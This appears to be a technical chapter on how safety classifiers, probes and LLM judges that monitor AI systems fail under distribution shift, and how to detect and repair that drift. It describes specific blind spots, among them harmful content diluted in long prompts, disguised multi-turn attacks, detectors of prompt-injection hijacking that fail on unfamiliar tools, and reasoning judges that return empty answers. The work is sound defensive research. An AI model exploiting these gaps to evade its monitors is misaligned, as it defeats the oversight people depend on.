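The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages scores over all the tokens. Suppose each harmful token scores 9, each harmless token scores −1 and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero. A prompt of 1,000 tokens with 200 harmful ones averages 1, so the probe flags it. With the same 200 harmful tokens among 900,000, the average is about −0.998, so the probe misses them. The attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but in a long prompt the harmless tokens together still outweigh the harmful ones.

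Using the highest-scoring tokens instead solves that problem, but a longer prompt makes it more likely that some harmless tokens will score highly by accident, much as a monitor is more likely to raise a false alarm during a longer agent run. As a compromise, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average as the score.

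An attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.34% of long attacks, but training it was 22 times as expensive. The selected probe avoids this expense. The researchers chose it after seeing the test results, so its 3.03% miss rate may be slightly too low, though that can't explain a gap of more than 80 points. The selected probe still missed 26.25% of attacks that built up over several turns, although its training data included such conversations. It also missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had disguised.

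Switching to a judge isn't a reliable solution either. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled long prompts well, but the smaller Flash Lite missed more than half of the long attacks. A developer would have to test the judge on prompts as long as those users send.

### New tools

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that classifiers trained on existing toxicity data, mostly from social media, did poorly on conversations with AI. Classifiers built for conversations now have similar trouble with agents that use tools. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in a tool's output is meant to redirect an agent. Its false-alarm rates on the two were similar, at 9% and 10%. *AgentDoG* (2026) found recall below 10% for another classifier, ShieldGemma, and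 suggests that such classifiers do poorly because their training data consist mainly of short dialogues.

A developer with a monitor built for agents may later connect a tool that the monitor wasn't trained on. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies this case directly, using detectors for agents that follow planted instructions instead of their user's. The researchers trained the detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 simulated runs in email, banking, web, coding and medical settings. The runs use 103 tools, and no two settings share a tool. The labels come from how each run was generated, so the study measures errors against those labels rather than agreement with people's judgements.

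One detector was a small neural network that read the sequence of tool names, along with features such as run length. When it knew every tool, it had an AUC of 0.936 and flagged 4.5% of harmless runs. When the researchers hid all the tool names, its AUC fell to 0.674 and it flagged 73.7% of harmless runs. A simpler detector that never used tool names stayed at an AUC of 0.830. Detectors that relied more heavily on tool names had lost their advantage by the time about half of the tool calls used unfamiliar tools.

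The false alarms came from the placeholder that the network uses for every unknown tool. The training runs contained no unknown tools, so the network never learned what the placeholder should mean, and the untrained placeholder happened to push scores towards "hijacked". When the researchers replaced a random fifth of the tool names with the placeholder during training, false alarms stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%. The AUC still fell to 0.794 because the detector had lost information.

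Abbasi and colleagues tested another detector, which reads the full text of each step, on five settings left out of its training, where all the tools were new. In three of them, its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6%. In the other two, email and banking, its sensitivity dropped to 62.0% and 34.5%. Such missed detections are harder to notice than a surge of false alarms. The detector's AUC stayed above 0.90 in all five settings, so it still ranked the runs well, but its threshold was wrong, as with the probes that Shire and Kim tested after model updates.

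The researchers also tried adjusting the thresholds without labels, using 200 new runs, so that each detector flagged as many runs as before. With 2% of runs hijacked, the sequence-reading network then detected only 12% to 27% of the hijacked runs.

A language model used as a judge handled new tools better than the detectors trained on AgentDrift. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B with AlignmentCheck, Meta's published instructions for checking whether an agent's latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. Its AUC was between 0.829 and 0.925 in the five settings. On AgentDojo, its AUC was 0.930, while every detector trained on AgentDrift was close to guessing, at 0.47 to 0.52. Meta had already evaluated the instructions on AgentDojo, so the judge's result there may be somewhat optimistic. The judge also depends on meaningful tool names, and hiding the names lowered its AUC on AgentDrift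 by 0.091.

Most of the judge's flags would still be false. If 2% of AgentDojo runs were hijacked, fewer than one in ten flags would be correct with Llama, and about one in three with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

New tools can also change how an agent writes familiar actions. An agent that used to book a hotel by filling in a structured form might instead book it with a line of text in a shell. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) rewrote thousands of labelled actions this way and showed both versions to eleven guards, which are monitors that approve or block an action before it runs. The actions and their effects stayed the same, so the old labels still applied.

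Four of the five guards built for agents blocked many more harmless actions in the shell version, with false-alarm rates 21 to 47 points higher on AgentDojo. TS-Guard's false-alarm rate rose from 7.8% to 29%. It also caught more of the bad actions, but the average of its sensitivity and specificity fell from 0.903 to 0.829, so it became less accurate as well as stricter. The fifth guard, StepGuard, hardly changed, and five guards are too few to show why. Two leading general models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, changed by at most 3.4 points.

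A short program that turns the shell commands back into structured calls removed the effect completely. It works because the study's commands follow a fixed pattern, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger don't claim that it would handle every kind of code an agent might write. Before connecting a shell, a developer could run the same test by rewriting labelled actions as shell commands and scoring them again, which takes no new labels. People would still need to label actions that only the new tool makes possible.

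## Noticing drift before new labels arrive: two experiments on safety classifiers

Human labels for new traffic can take days or weeks to collect, and a developer has to decide when to pay for them. Between labelling rounds, the developer has only unlabelled traffic and the monitor's own output. Several methods check these for signs of drift, but they can only detect change, and a monitor can become less accurate without any change they would detect.

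### Four signals and their blind spots

| Signal | What the developer compares with earlier traffic | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Wording or embeddings of recent items | A rare new kind of misbehaviour in traffic that otherwise looks the same |
| Scores | Distribution of the monitor's scores | Bad items that score like harmless ones |
| Flag rate | Share of items flagged | Bad items that pass as ordinary traffic |
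| Estimated error | Average chance of a mistake, according to the monitor's confidence | Mistakes made with high confidence |

The monitor from the earlier examples has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. When 2% of items are bad, it flags 3,760 of every 100,000 items and misses 200 bad ones. If an unseen kind of misbehaviour then takes over 1% of the traffic, and the monitor catches only 4% of it, flags rise to 3,762 and missed bad items to 1,158. The flag rate barely changes because the monitor flags the new items about as often as it flags traffic in general.

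*DriftGuard*'s results on Civil Comments are a real example of this. Between the earlier and later comments, the share that its classifier flagged fell by only 0.11 percentage points, and the average score and the classifier's uncertainty barely changed. Yet toxic comments that the classifier missed rose from 6.5% to 7.7% of all comments. The three signals that crossed their thresholds all relied on labels or annotations, which a live service wouldn't have had yet.

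Signals that don't need labels detect drift better when the change is large. When *DriftGuard* switched its classifier from ordinary toxic comments to a dataset of hate speech that people had written to fool classifiers, the flagged share rose by 16.5 percentage points and uncertainty rose sharply. Even then, the measure of change in wording reached only 0.28, below its alarm threshold of 0.30.

Estimated error seems to come closest to what a developer wants to know. If a monitor gives each verdict an accurate probability of being right, the average of those probabilities equals the share of correct verdicts. A thousand verdicts with an average of 0.97 should include about 30 mistakes. Sandoval and Topcu prove this equality for safe and unsafe verdicts separately, and point out that it holds only while the probabilities are accurate for current traffic. Drift can make them inaccurate. Suppose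 the monitor in the example is 99% sure that each new bad item it passes is harmless. The 960 extra misses then add only about 10 to the estimated number of mistakes. The toxicity classifier of Sahoo and colleagues, which stayed confident in most of its wrong answers, would have the same problem.

### Testing the same stream again and again

A developer who watches any of these signals needs a higher alarm threshold than is usual for a single test, because the chance of a false alarm grows with repeated tests, just as it does over an agent's many actions. If nothing changes and the days are independent, a daily test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 79% chance of raising at least one in a month. Testing a sliding window after every new item means that successive tests use overlapping data, so each test adds less to the total risk, but there are far more of them.

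One remedy is to simulate the whole monitoring period. The developer replays many streams of drift-free traffic, records the highest value the test statistic reaches in each, and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of streams would cross it. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, did this with 50 streams per setting and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of the highest values. Sandoval and Topcu used 4,000 simulated streams of 19,000 items each and limited the chance of a false alarm to 30% per stream.

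Such a limit applies only to streams of the simulated length. On clean traffic, Sandoval and Topcu's test raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 streams, or 15.6%. At that rate, a service that handles 19,000 conversations a day would get a false alarm about once a week, and one that handles a million would get eight or nine a day. All 90 streams came from a single body of traffic, so the true rate is less certain than their number suggests. Tests based on e-processes can keep a fixed limit on false alarms however long they run.

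Fifty simulated streams is also a small sample for estimating a 97th percentile. Leong measured false-alarm rates from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier, using prompts that overlapped with those used to set the thresholds.

### Separate error estimates for safe and unsafe verdicts

Sandoval and Topcu's method, Regime-Conditional Verification, adds a small correction layer to an existing safety classifier, which labels each pair of user prompt and model response as safe or unsafe. The layer consists of two probes on the classifier's own activations, not the monitored model's. One probe estimates the chance that a safe verdict missed a violation, and the other estimates the chance that an unsafe verdict blocked something harmless. A single probe for both kinds of mistake did worse in all 60 paired comparisons.

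The layer reverses a verdict when it estimates that the verdict is more likely wrong than right. With Llama Guard 3 on WildGuardMix, one of the two datasets from the earlier comparison with GPT-5-Nano, these reversals raised agreement with the written policy from 92.3% to 94.3%. The layer caught 34.6% of the unsafe items that Llama Guard had passed, and the share of harmless items blocked fell from 4.1% to 2.6%.

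The drift alarm uses the same estimates. For each kind of verdict, the test tracks how often the estimated chance of being correct is below 95%, and how often it is below 50%. It keeps a running total for each of these rates. An item raises the total if it fits a higher rate of doubtful verdicts better than the old rate, and lowers it otherwise. The total can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't hide a later rise. The test raises an alarm when any of the four totals crosses its threshold.

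To simulate drift, Sandoval and Topcu left ten categories of harm in WildGuardMix out of the probes' training data. Each run started with 2,000 ordinary items. Over the next 19,000 items, they mixed in one of the omitted categories, raising its share steadily from zero to 30%. They ran each category ten times with different random seeds. All 100 runs raised an alarm, at a median injected share of 11.5%. By then, about 7,300 items had passed since the injection began, about 420 of them from the new category. A few of the alarms may have been false alarms that happened to occur during the injection period.

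Every first alarm came from the safe verdicts, which is consistent with these categories mostly causing missed violations. No category mainly caused overblocking, so the researchers built two artificial streams of harmless items that Llama Guard wrongly blocks. These streams raised alarms among the unsafe verdicts in all 20 runs, at a median share of 5.7%. A developer can therefore use an alarm to tell roughly which kind of mistake to look for, which isn't possible from the flag rate alone.

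As an alarm, Regime-Conditional Verification has little advantage over a standard comparison of the classifier's scores. The simpler test also detected all 100 injections, at a median share of 13.4%, with no false alarms in the 90 clean streams. Regime-Conditional Verification detected the change about 1,200 items sooner but with many more false alarms. Its probes are more useful after the alarm, when the developer can retrain them without changing the classifier.

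### Alarm, audit, repair and fine-tuning

In Sandoval and Topcu's procedure, every alarm leads to an audit with new labels:

1. The developer labels 300 items from the changed traffic and uses them to retrain and recalibrate the two probes.
2. A separate set of 300 labelled items tests the result. It passes if recall is at most five percentage points below its level before the drift, and overblocking at most five points above.
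3. If it fails, the developer labels another 300 items and tries again, up to four times in total.
4. If the fourth attempt fails, the developer fine-tunes the classifier itself.

A repair that succeeds at the first attempt uses 600 labels, and four failed attempts use 1,500. The researchers ran the procedure on 100 episodes of drift, again ten for each category. The repair met the earlier standard in 79 episodes, including 64 at the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600.

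When the researchers removed the limit and used every available item, 87 episodes passed. The other 13 never passed, even with 1,817 to 3,720 labels. Going from 300 labels to the maximum changed recall by a median of zero points. So more labels of the same kind often won't help after a failed first audit.

### How much the repairs achieved

The figure of 79 out of 100 makes the repairs look more effective than they were. Among the 79 accepted repairs, recall improved in 44, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, with a median gain of 1.4 points. In the one episode for which Sandoval and Topcu give the exact standard, recall had to be at least 76.05%. The old probes' median recall in the 79 episodes was 79.2%, so if other episodes had similar standards, more than half of the old probes would probably have passed without any repair. The old probes may have done well partly because the alarms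 came early, before the new category had lowered their recall much. Even so, the experiment is weaker evidence for repair than for detection.

The test that decides whether a repair passes is also noisy. One of these 300-item sets had only 47 unsafe items, so each one missed lowered recall by about two points. On a set like that, probes whose true recall was still the original 81% would fail about one time in six, and probes whose true recall had dropped to 71% would pass about one time in four.

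Sandoval and Topcu tried the last resort, fine-tuning, on one episode that had failed after 3,720 labels. They fine-tuned Llama Guard on 480 of the labelled items, five times with different random seeds. The classifier's own recall rose by 6.3 points on average, but four of the five versions blocked too many harmless items. Retraining the probes on top of the fine-tuned classifier fixed this, and all five versions met the standard on a larger set of 2,820 items. The original classifier with retrained probes also met it on that set. So the original failure was an artefact of the small test set, and the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning was necessary. A developer could avoid such a mistake by labelling more unsafe items for the test set before changing the classifier.

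### A language model in place of human labellers

GPT-5-Nano, not people, labelled every item in these audits by applying the written policy, and the researchers treated its labels as correct. On WildGuardMix, the kappa between its labels and the dataset's original labels, which Sandoval and Topcu describe as human, is only 0.77.

On WildGuardMix, Llama Guard already agreed with the original labels more often than GPT-5-Nano did, on 95.0% of items compared with 93.0%. After the correction layer had learned from GPT-5-Nano, Llama Guard's agreement with the original labels fell to 94.6%, although its agreement with GPT-5-Nano rose. For WildGuard, a classifier trained on most of the same items, agreement with the original labels fell from 98.7% to 95.7%. Classifiers that started below GPT-5-Nano's level improved. Llama Guard, for instance, rose from 89.2% to 92.2% on the other dataset.

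The correction layer thus moved classifiers towards the labeller's level of agreement, raising those below it and lowering those above it. Before using a language model for audits, a developer should have people label a sample and check that the model's labels match theirs more often than the current monitor's do. Sandoval and Topcu score the repairs only against GPT-5-Nano, so nobody knows how many of the 79 would have satisfied human labellers.

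### Drift without an alarm

The researchers also injected several categories, one after another, into each of five deployments. After each successful repair, they added the injected category to the reference traffic so that the test would treat it as normal. Three runs ended when a repair failed. In the other two, the next category (fraud in one, material harm in the other) never raised an alarm.

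When injected on their own, both categories had set off the alarm in all ten runs. Here they arrived after three or four other categories, when injected items already made up 42.5% and 54.4% of the reference traffic, and their arrival no longer shifted the watched counts. Without an alarm there is no audit and there are no labels, so the developer can't tell whether the monitor handled the new items well or missed them. Updating the reference after a repair is sensible, because otherwise the old drift would keep raising alarms, but it can make later drift harder to detect.

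Real drift may also be slower or messier than the simulation. Sandoval and Topcu injected one category at a time and kept increasing its share of traffic. A new kind of misuse that levelled off at 5% of traffic would stay below the share at which most of their runs raised an alarm. It might still set off the test eventually, since the running totals accumulate, but the experiment doesn't show when. A small random sample of human labels, collected even when no signal has raised an alarm, is the only direct check on such cases, though it will contain few bad items if they are rare.

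The method also needs access to the classifier's activations, which a vendor's API usually doesn't provide. When the researchers gave the probes only the classifier's confidence score, the layer caught 9.9% of the unsafe items that Llama Guard had missed on WildGuardMix, compared with 34.6% using activations. Llama Guard had confidently rated most of the missed items safe, so their scores showed little sign of the mistake. A developer with only the scores could still run the simpler alarm, but would need another way to repair the monitor.

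### Detection delay by type of shift

Leong studied that simpler kind of alarm on four classifiers. The test compared the first 100 or 200 scores in a stream, the reference, with a sliding window of the same number of recent scores. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is found by calculating the share of each set below every possible cutoff and taking the largest difference between the two shares. If 90% of reference scores but only 60% of recent ones are below 0.2, the statistic is at least 0.30.

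Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new type. The table shows the average number of new prompts needed to raise an alarm. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small text classifiers, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are much larger language models.

| New prompts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased harmful requests | 28 | 35 | 70 | 86 |
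| Harmful requests mixing languages | 32 | 33 | 94 | 83 |
| Harmful requests within long harmless text | 25 | 30 | 47 | 44 |
| Public jailbreak prompts | 24 | 25 | 42 | 28 |
| Harmful requests with an attack string added | 37 | 25 | 28 | 28 |

The shift that takes longest to detect varies by classifier. Paraphrases were among the slowest to detect for the two language models, while attack strings were the slowest for DeBERTa. A developer who tests an alarm on one classifier can't assume the same delays on another.

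All 800 streams eventually raised an alarm. Leong counts 694 of them (86.8%) as successes and excludes the rest because either the alarm came before the new prompts or a matching stream without new prompts also raised one. The 86.8% therefore reflects false alarms and doesn't measure missed shifts.

It is unsurprising that the test detected these shifts, because the traffic changed suddenly from entirely harmless to mostly harmful, and a classifier that still worked would score much of it higher. A developer watching the flag rate would presumably have noticed many of these changes too. Leong acknowledges that the experiment measures whether the test detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. In the row for long harmless text, the software cut off each prompt after 1,000 characters, so in two thirds of cases the classifier never received the harmful part. The harmless text around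 it was the main cause of the alarm in that row.

Smaller changes are much harder to detect. In a simulation where new prompts made up a constant share of traffic, the KS test needed a share of 20% to detect at least 80% of cases. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations much as Sandoval and Topcu's running totals do, reached the same detection rate at a share of 4%, after about 930 prompts. The simulated scores came from a distribution fitted to DeBERTa's scores, and each test started exactly when the change did, so the tests would probably do worse in a real deployment.

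False alarms were a bigger problem on varied traffic. Leong set the KS threshold on one dataset of harmless prompts, then ran the test on a harmless mixture that also included ordinary chat, code and creative writing. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a sample of the mixture brought it down to 2.6%. A developer would therefore have to set the threshold on the product's own traffic and reset it when a new group of users arrives, even if their prompts are harmless. CUSUM raised a false alarm in every stream in one run of this experiment but in only 6.6% of streams in another, and Leong did not establish why.

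### What a conformal guarantee covers

Leong also tested a way to make a classifier more cautious after an alarm without collecting new labels. Conformal prediction replaces each verdict with a set of labels that should contain the correct one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. For each item in a labelled calibration set, the method computes one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, so a high value means a bad mistake. With 300 items and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 271st smallest value. For a new item, the prediction set includes every label whose value is at or below the threshold. If the set contains both labels or neither, the classifier abstains, and a person can decide.

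If new items come from the same distribution as the calibration items, the set contains the right label at least 90% of the time. This guarantee is an average over all items, so when 2% of the traffic is harmful, it can hold even if the set misses the right label for every harmful item. Drift removes the guarantee because the new items come from a different distribution.

A weighted version is meant to restore it by giving more weight to calibration items that resemble the new traffic. The exact weight is the probability of the item's text in the new traffic divided by its probability in the old. This works if the weights are accurate and the right label for a given text hasn't changed. The developer has to estimate the weights. Leong did so with a logistic regression trained to distinguish old items from new ones by their embeddings, and kept every weight between 0.1 and 10.

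When requests were paraphrased, DeBERTa's coverage, the share of its prediction sets that contained the right label, fell from 91% to 39.5%. Weighting raised it to 78.5%, still short of the target. For the other three classifiers, weighting raised coverage by at most ten points on any type of shift. The embeddings had so many dimensions that the regression could separate old items from new ones perfectly, so nearly every calibration item received the minimum weight. Equal weights have the same effect as no weighting, and the output includes no warning of this. Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised Llama Guard's coverage on the public jailbreak prompts from 55.5% to 88.5% and ShieldGemma's from 69.0% to 89.5%.

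Even these gains are hard to interpret. All of Leong's calibration items were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful, which is a more extreme change than the theory of weighting allows for. Leong also didn't measure how often the sets contained both labels. Such a set is always correct but amounts to an abstention, so high coverage could mean that the classifier abstained on most items. A developer should track how often the classifier abstains as well as its coverage, because people have to read every item it abstains on.

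### Judges that run out of tokens

Some monitor failures can be detected directly from unlabelled traffic. For example, a reasoning model used as a judge returns an empty answer if its hidden reasoning uses up the limit on output tokens, which covers both the reasoning and the visible answer. Developers may set this limit low to save money because the judge only has to return a single number.

Leong asked three reasoning models released in 2025 (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to rate the risk of 100 prompts. With a limit of 16 tokens, none returned a valid score. With 500 tokens, each returned valid scores for 99 or 100 of the prompts and separated harmful from harmless ones perfectly.

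The effect of such a failure depends on how the software treats an empty answer. Leong's code recorded empty answers as the highest risk, so in a first screening 12 of 31 models seemed to flag everything, which a developer would notice quickly. If the code instead recorded empty answers as safe, the judge would pass every harmful prompt.

With a limit between these extremes, changing traffic can cause the failure gradually. For o3, half of the answers were valid at a limit of 46 tokens on simple harmless questions, but harmful requests with an attack string added needed 117 tokens to reach the same rate. Leong's fitted curves imply that at a limit of 80 tokens, the judge would return a valid score for 99.7% of the harmless questions and 15% of the harmful requests. If 1% of the traffic were harmful, 98.9% of all answers would be valid, so the overall rate would look healthy even though the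 judge failed to score most of the harmful requests.

The harmful requests differed from the harmless questions in length as well as content, so Leong can't say which difference made o3 reason for longer. If length matters, users who start pasting in longer documents could push a judge over its limit even if nobody changes the judge or its prompt. Current models will have different thresholds, but the same failure is possible wherever hidden reasoning counts towards the limit.

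Leong recommends treating an empty answer as a failure of the monitor, never as a safe verdict. The software could then retry with a higher limit or send the item to a person. Because the overall share of valid answers can hide the problem, a developer should also track that share separately for long inputs and for a stored set of known harmful prompts.

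## Telling a changed product from a changed judge: fixed anchor sets

A fall in scores can come from a change in either the product or the judge, whereas an empty answer suggests a problem with the judge. Suppose a judge rates a product's conversations from 0 to 1 for how well the AI follows its rules, and the weekly average drops from 0.85 to 0.78. The product may have got worse, or the vendor may have updated the model behind the judge so that it now gives the same conversations lower scores. A developer who guesses wrong will either roll back a product that was working well or leave a faulty one running.

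Vendors can update a model through fine-tuning, quantization, further reinforcement learning or just a new system prompt, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), and they don't always announce it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for unannounced changes in 189 endpoints, each a model served by one of ten companies. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, but a sudden large shift suggests that the model or the software running it has changed.

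They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in the 19 OpenAI endpoints. At that rate, an average endpoint would change about once every 14 months. No provider confirmed a change, though one said it makes changes regularly. The check costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint and can detect a single step of fine-tuning. However, only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such models, returned the probabilities the check needs. The check also can't show whether the judge's verdicts have changed. To find that out, a developer needs items whose text and correct labels stay the same.

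### Anchors and the gap

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses an anchor set to test whether the judge has changed. The anchor set is a fixed collection of human-labelled items that the developer sets aside before monitoring starts. The current judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor after every few items of live traffic. The anchors' text and labels don't come from that traffic, so a worse product can't affect them, and a shift in the judge's scores on them means the judge has changed.

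With the judge's score y and the human label h both between 0 and 1, Li calculates a rescaled gap:

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

A gap of 0.5 means exact agreement. If people gave a response 0.75 and the judge gives it 0.50, the gap is 0.375. The baseline b is the average gap over all the anchors at the start. A judge that was always a little stricter than people has a baseline below 0.5, but that constant difference doesn't affect the test. The test can therefore show that a judge has changed, but not whether its scores were ever accurate.

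### Evidence that multiplies

Li tracks the gap with an e-process, which works like a series of fair bets. The developer starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets, before each anchor, that the gap will be above the baseline. The result multiplies the money by

e = 1 + λ × (g − b)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen using earlier anchors only. If the judge hasn't changed, g equals b on average, so the average multiplier is 1 and no betting strategy has an expected profit. Ville's inequality, published in 1939, then limits the chance that the money ever reaches 200 times its starting value to 1 in 200. Because the limit covers the whole run, the developer can check the total after every anchor without adding to the risk of a false alarm.

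This bet pays off if the judge becomes more generous. A second one, with b − g in place of g − b, pays off if the judge becomes stricter. With R rubrics there are 2R bets, and the test raises an alarm when any of them reaches

2R / α

where α is the highest acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. With five rubrics and α = 0.05, the threshold is 10 / 0.05 = 200. Each of the ten bets has at most a 0.5% chance of reaching it by luck, so the total risk is at most 5%.

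If every anchor multiplied the evidence by 1.05, the test would need 109 anchors to reach 200, since ln 200 / ln 1.05 is 108.6. With one anchor for every five items of traffic, that takes 545 items. When a judge becomes more generous by 0.05, the highest average multiplier possible is roughly 1.05, because the rescaling halves the shift to 0.025 and the largest bet that Li's method allows is about 2 when the baseline is near one half.

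Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, which slows the evidence's growth. If the multipliers alternated between 1.25 and 0.85, their average would still be 1.05, but each pair would multiply the evidence by 1.0625 instead of 1.1025. The test would then need about 175 anchors. The method also has to estimate a good bet size as it runs, which takes even more anchors.

The limit on false alarms holds only if the baseline is exact. Li had each judge score every item once and replayed the stored scores in all the experiments, so the baseline was exact. A live judge may score the same text differently on another day, which would make a baseline from a single pass slightly wrong. Given enough anchors, the e-process will flag a small constant error as a real change. A developer should therefore average several passes when setting the baseline.

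### The guard window

A separate monitor tracks the quality of the product itself. In Li's version, a cheap judge scores every item, a stronger judge scores a sample, and a prediction-powered method combines the two sets of scores. The monitor raises an alarm when quality on any rubric, within any topic, seems to have fallen more than 0.05 below its usual level. Because it relies on the stronger judge's scores, it can also raise an alarm if that judge becomes stricter, even when the product has not got worse.

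When the product alarm sounds, the developer waits for a fixed number of further items, the guard window W, before deciding what changed. If the anchor alarm has sounded by the end of that window, even if it sounded before the product alarm, the developer concludes that the judge changed. Otherwise, the developer concludes that the product changed.

The product can't affect the anchors, so the chance of wrongly blaming the judge for a product fault is at most α, however long the window is. The opposite error, blaming the product for a judge change, occurs when the product alarm sounds more than W items before the anchors show the change. A longer window makes this error rarer and adds only delay. More frequent anchors also make it rarer but require more judge calls.

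### How the method performed

Li tested the method on two public datasets with human ratings, each with 1,498 items. HelpSteer2 contains chatbot responses rated on five rubrics, and TL;DR contains summaries rated on four. The stronger judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Li ran 60 simulated streams for each condition. Each stream had 1,200 items, and any change started after the first 300. The judge rescored one of 200 anchors after every five items. Li set α at 0.1, so the alarm threshold on HelpSteer2 was 100.

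In the first real judge change, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the original judge and gave scores 0.02 to 0.07 higher on most rubrics. In the second, the judge's model stayed the same but its instructions became stricter, for example telling it to choose the lower score when two seemed to fit. This lowered most scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR.

| | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
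|---|---|---|
| New judge model, change detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, judge blamed, W = 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, judge blamed, W = 150 | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, judge blamed, W = 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms on unchanged streams, e-process | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms on unchanged streams, rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |

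Detecting the new model took a median of 498 items on HelpSteer2, or about 100 anchors. With 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 items, the method detected it in only 4 of 60 streams. The figure of 60 out of 60 may be slightly too high, because Li elsewhere gives a detection rate of 97%, presumably leaving out two streams in which the alarm came before the change.

None of the streams with the new judge led to a wrong verdict against the product, but this was an easy test because the product monitor reacts only to falling scores and the new judge's scores mostly rose. Li calls the change of judge a silent version update, but the new judge was a smaller model, so an ordinary update could be easier or harder to detect.

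The stricter prompt is a better test of attribution because it does push the product monitor towards a false alarm. In half of the 120 streams, the product got worse at the same time. Li counts a verdict against the judge as correct there too, reasoning that nobody can trust the product alarm until the judge is fixed. With the longest window, 53 of the 110 correct verdicts on HelpSteer2 came from such streams. A developer who fixed only the judge would miss a real product fault in all of them, so developers need to check the product again after every verdict against the judge.

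After every anchor, the rolling z-test compares the average gap in a recent window with the baseline, using the usual 5% threshold. Its false alarms have the same cause as those of the daily tests discussed earlier. A Page–Hinkley test, an older method for detecting change, kept false alarms to 8% on HelpSteer2 after Li calibrated its threshold on unchanged streams, but it detected the new model in only 8% of streams.

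Rescoring anchors too infrequently can cause a change in the judge to be mistaken for a change in the product. In another test, Li lowered all the judge's scores by about 0.25. With 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 items, the product alarm usually went off before the judge alarm, and 48 of 60 judge changes on HelpSteer2 were wrongly attributed to the product. With 200 anchors and one rescoring every five items, none were. The full system cost 64% as much as having the stronger judge score every item, and the anchors accounted for 20 of those 64 percentage points.

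### Anchors for a monitor that only flags or passes

Li's judges rate quality on a scale. For a monitor that only flags or passes an item, y and h are each 0 or 1, and the average gap can stay the same despite a serious change. Suppose half the anchors are bad, and an update lowers the monitor's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 and its specificity from 0.98 to 0.88. The extra misses and extra false flags cancel exactly in the average gap, so the e-process cannot detect the change.

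Treating the bad anchors and the harmless ones as two separate rubrics solves this. With α = 0.05, the threshold becomes 4 / 0.05 = 80. Detecting the fall in sensitivity would take about 100 rescored bad anchors on average, even with the largest allowed bet from the start. A developer should therefore include many more bad items than live traffic contains and rescore them often.

### When the date of the change is known

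A developer who chooses when to replace the judge only needs to have both versions score the same anchors once and compare the paired scores, rather than test continuously. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how many anchors this takes, using 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. The study covered five replacements of a judge with a newer model from the same company.

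Two of the five made the judge more generous, by 45 and 125 points, and three made it stricter, by 19, 71 and 133 points. A paired comparison on 20 essays detected each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time. The 19-point change needed about 100 essays, because an average over 20 has a standard error of roughly 10 to 23 points. That error comes from variation between essays, since the difference between two versions' scores had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points.

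Pairing is part of why so few anchors were enough. Li's test compares each gap with the average over all the anchors, so differences between easy and hard anchors add noise. Subtracting the old judge's stored score for the same anchor would remove much of that noise. The developer has to save those scores in advance because the old judge may become unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, partway through the study when its provider restricted it as a legacy model.

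The largest change came when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, which would have looked on a dashboard like a 133-point decline in students' writing. Recalibrating each version against 100 human-scored essays removed the false decline on average, though any one recalibration was typically off by about 7 points. Recalibration reduced the typical error on a single essay only from 191 points to 160, because it corrected each judge's average and the judges also disagreed with people about which essays were better.

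### Three ways in which a new judge can differ

Comparing averages can't detect that kind of disagreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes three failures that need different repairs.

| Failure | Effect on the scores | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Moved origin | All items shift up or down together and keep their order | Recalibrate with the anchors |
| Changed order | Some items swap places | Rescore the old items with the new judge, or keep the old judge |
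| Lost resolution | Most items get the same score | Do not use the new judge |

In their model, a judge assesses an item on several criteria, weights and adds up the assessments, adds a constant and converts the total into a score. An update that changes only the constant moves the origin of the scale. New weights can change the order of items, because an item strong on one criterion may overtake an item strong on another. If the conversion becomes nearly flat, the judge can assess items differently but give them almost identical scores.

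Recalibration can't restore the order. Suppose the old judge gave two items a 6, and the new one gives them a 4 and an 8. Any rule that converts old scores into new ones must give both items the same score, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

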